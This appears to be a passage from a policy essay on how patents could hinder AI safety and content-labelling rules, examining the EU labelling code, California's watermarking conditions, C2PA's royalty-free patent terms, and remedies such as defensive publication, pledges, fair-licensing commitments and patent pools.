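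Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the code's second draft recommended both a watermark in the content and secure metadata, which is information attached to a file. The final version recommends watermarking free-form text of more than 200 characters and asks providers to offer a detection tool, normally free of charge, according to the law firm PLMJ's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). If a patent owner charged a royalty for each use of the detector, the provider would normally have to pay it without being able to charge the user.

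A company could repeat what Unocal did with California's gasoline rules. Developers of marking and detection techniques helped draft the European code. If one of them had applied for a patent just before the second draft appeared in March 2026, the application could have stayed secret until about September 2027, more than a year after the duty began. There is no sign that anyone did this. The Commission's announcement invites sellers of marking tools to sign the code but mentions no promise about their patents. A regulator that learns of such a patent too late may have no power over the owner, as the CPSC found with SawStop.

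California's law also uses conditional licences. A provider that licenses its AI system to another company must require that company to keep the marking feature working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the company has disabled it. An elected legislature chose this condition and companies only enforce it, whereas critics objected that the Broad Institute had chosen its gene-editing conditions without consulting the people they would affect.

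### The patent terms of the C2PA standard

Developers can provide the metadata through Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose first steering members included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A Content Credential is a signed record of how someone made or edited a file, and software can use it to detect whether the file has changed since it was signed. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, takes the European code's mention of "relevant standards" to mean C2PA's metadata and a related standard.

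C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification includes a patent policy. Companies in C2PA's working groups agree to grant royalty-free licenses to their essential claims, the patent claims that nobody can avoid infringing while following the standard. C2PA took these terms from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web.

Under W3C's 2004 policy, the licence must be available to everyone worldwide. The owner can ask for a free licence to the user's own essential claims in return, and can suspend the licence if the user sues the owner over such claims, but can't otherwise restrict the user's behaviour. To let everyone use the standard, C2PA members have therefore given up the power to make an AI developer accept a safety audit in return for an essential patent licence.

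A member can exclude a patent from its promise, but only by giving notice before C2PA adopts the relevant version of the standard. C2PA publishes the notice so the other members have a chance to design around the patent. If the patent application is still secret, the member must supply the application's text or identify the part of the draft standard it affects. Any patent the member does not list stays covered by the promise. If California's regulator had asked for terms like these in 1991, Unocal would have had to reveal its gasoline application or license the patent for free.

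C2PA's membership agreement comes from the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that hosts standards projects. Version 5.0.1 of the agreement also makes members' patent promises binding on anyone who later acquires the patents. A company that leaves C2PA remains bound by its existing promises, which also cover material that was in a draft 45 days before it left.

The main gap is that companies outside C2PA have promised nothing. The agreement doesn't guarantee that the standard avoids other people's patents, so an outsider could still demand a royalty.

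C2PA's terms probably don't cover most watermarks either. The standard lets developers use a watermark to reconnect a file with its record after someone has removed the metadata. But developers can choose which watermark to use, so a patent on any one of them is unlikely to be essential to the standard. A developer could therefore use every C2PA member's essential patents for free and still have to pay for the watermark that the European code recommends.

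The terms could also become weaker if the standard moves to another organisation. C2PA's technical group is responsible for considering a move to a formal body such as W3C or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO lets patent owners charge reasonable royalties. Existing promises would presumably continue, but new participants might offer less generous terms.

Free patents do not guarantee equal access to the system. Software that checks a Content Credential also checks whether the signer's certificate came from an issuer on a trusted list. C2PA (2025) says that any issuer meeting its published requirements can be included. If an AI company follows the standard but has no certificate from a listed issuer, users might still see its images marked as untrusted. C2PA can therefore set conditions for taking part, much as a patent owner sets conditions for a licence, and its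 conditions apply even in countries where nobody has a patent.

### Comparing the remedies

An inventor who wants a safety method to spread can publish it, patent it and promise not to sue, or patent it and promise to license it on fair terms. Several owners can also pool their patents.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive publication | Later patents on the same method | Patents on real improvements; earlier applications that are still secret |
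| Irrevocable pledge | Lawsuits by the owner and, if well drafted, by later owners | Other people's patents; disputes over any exceptions |
| Fair-licensing commitment | Refusal to license; clearly excessive royalties | Disputes over what is fair; the cost of the royalty |
| Patent pool | Lawsuits between members; separate negotiations with each owner | Owners who stay outside; possible antitrust violations |

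Publication is the cheapest of these options, and the most attractive for a method that developers can adopt without much investment. IBM published a bulletin for forty years to keep others from patenting what it described. A description is more useful in a database that patent examiners search than on a company's blog, because an examiner who misses the description may grant someone else a patent that is expensive to overturn.

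An irrevocable pledge requires the inventor to pay for a patent and then give up the income from it. The inventor gets little in return except the ability to countersue, so a university or small laboratory might as well publish. A pledge makes more sense for a company that already has patents. The pledge should name the patents, bind future owners and make only narrow exceptions. OpenAI's pledge makes too broad an exception, because it excludes anyone whose activities harm the company or its users.

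A fair-licensing commitment suits a start-up that needs income, but people can disagree enormously about what is fair. Motorola promised reasonable terms on patents needed for wireless and video standards, then offered Microsoft a licence that Microsoft calculated would cost more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 a judge set the royalty at about $1.8 million. Few small developers could afford to fight such a case. A patent owner can avoid most of these disputes by publishing a price in advance, as National Semiconductor did. Even a low price would be awkward for free software, because its developers cannot count the copies.

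Calvin and Leung's proposed patent pool is more ambitious. AI developers would license patents to one another, agree on ethical standards, and license outsiders only if they accepted the same standards. Membership could also depend on following those standards. They think this would be easier if a few companies came to dominate AI, since fewer companies would have to agree.

They cite several pools as precedents. One let manufacturers license eight companies' DVD patents in a single deal, and another, the Open Invention Network, protects Linux software from patent lawsuits. These show that pools can collect royalties and prevent lawsuits, but neither was created to enforce ethical standards. The University of Toronto's insulin pool was closer because it came with strict quality rules, but one university ran it and did not have to reach agreement with competitors.

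A pool of only safety patents would have little power over anyone. Some of the most important safety methods are already free to use, and expelling a reckless member would take away its right to use the patented ones. It would be better to license safety patents to everyone for free and attach the conditions to patents that make models cheaper or more capable. Calvin and Leung don't discuss this version, which would give the pool more leverage but require companies to contribute more valuable patents, so fewer might join.

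Such a pool would also need a definition of a safety patent. The Open Invention Network solved a similar problem for Linux with a written list of the software its members' promises cover, which it updates periodically. A safety pool could list uses instead, such as screening a chatbot's answers for help with biological weapons. A developer could then use a patented filter for that purpose without payment, but would have no right to use it to keep competitors' names out of its chatbot.

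Calvin and Leung warn that a joint refusal to license patents could break antitrust law. Members of a patent pool could easily defend an agreement to share safety patents with everyone, but they would have much more trouble defending one that withheld patents from any company that trains a model above a certain size, especially a competitor. The US Justice Department will review a proposed pool in advance, as it did for video patents in 1997, so the members could learn of any objections before they started.

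These remedies bind only patent owners who agree to them. Regulators could partly address this by asking everyone who helps draft a technical rule to accept terms like C2PA's, which would require them to either disclose their relevant patents or license them for free. A company that did not help draft the rule could still assert a patent later and demand payment.
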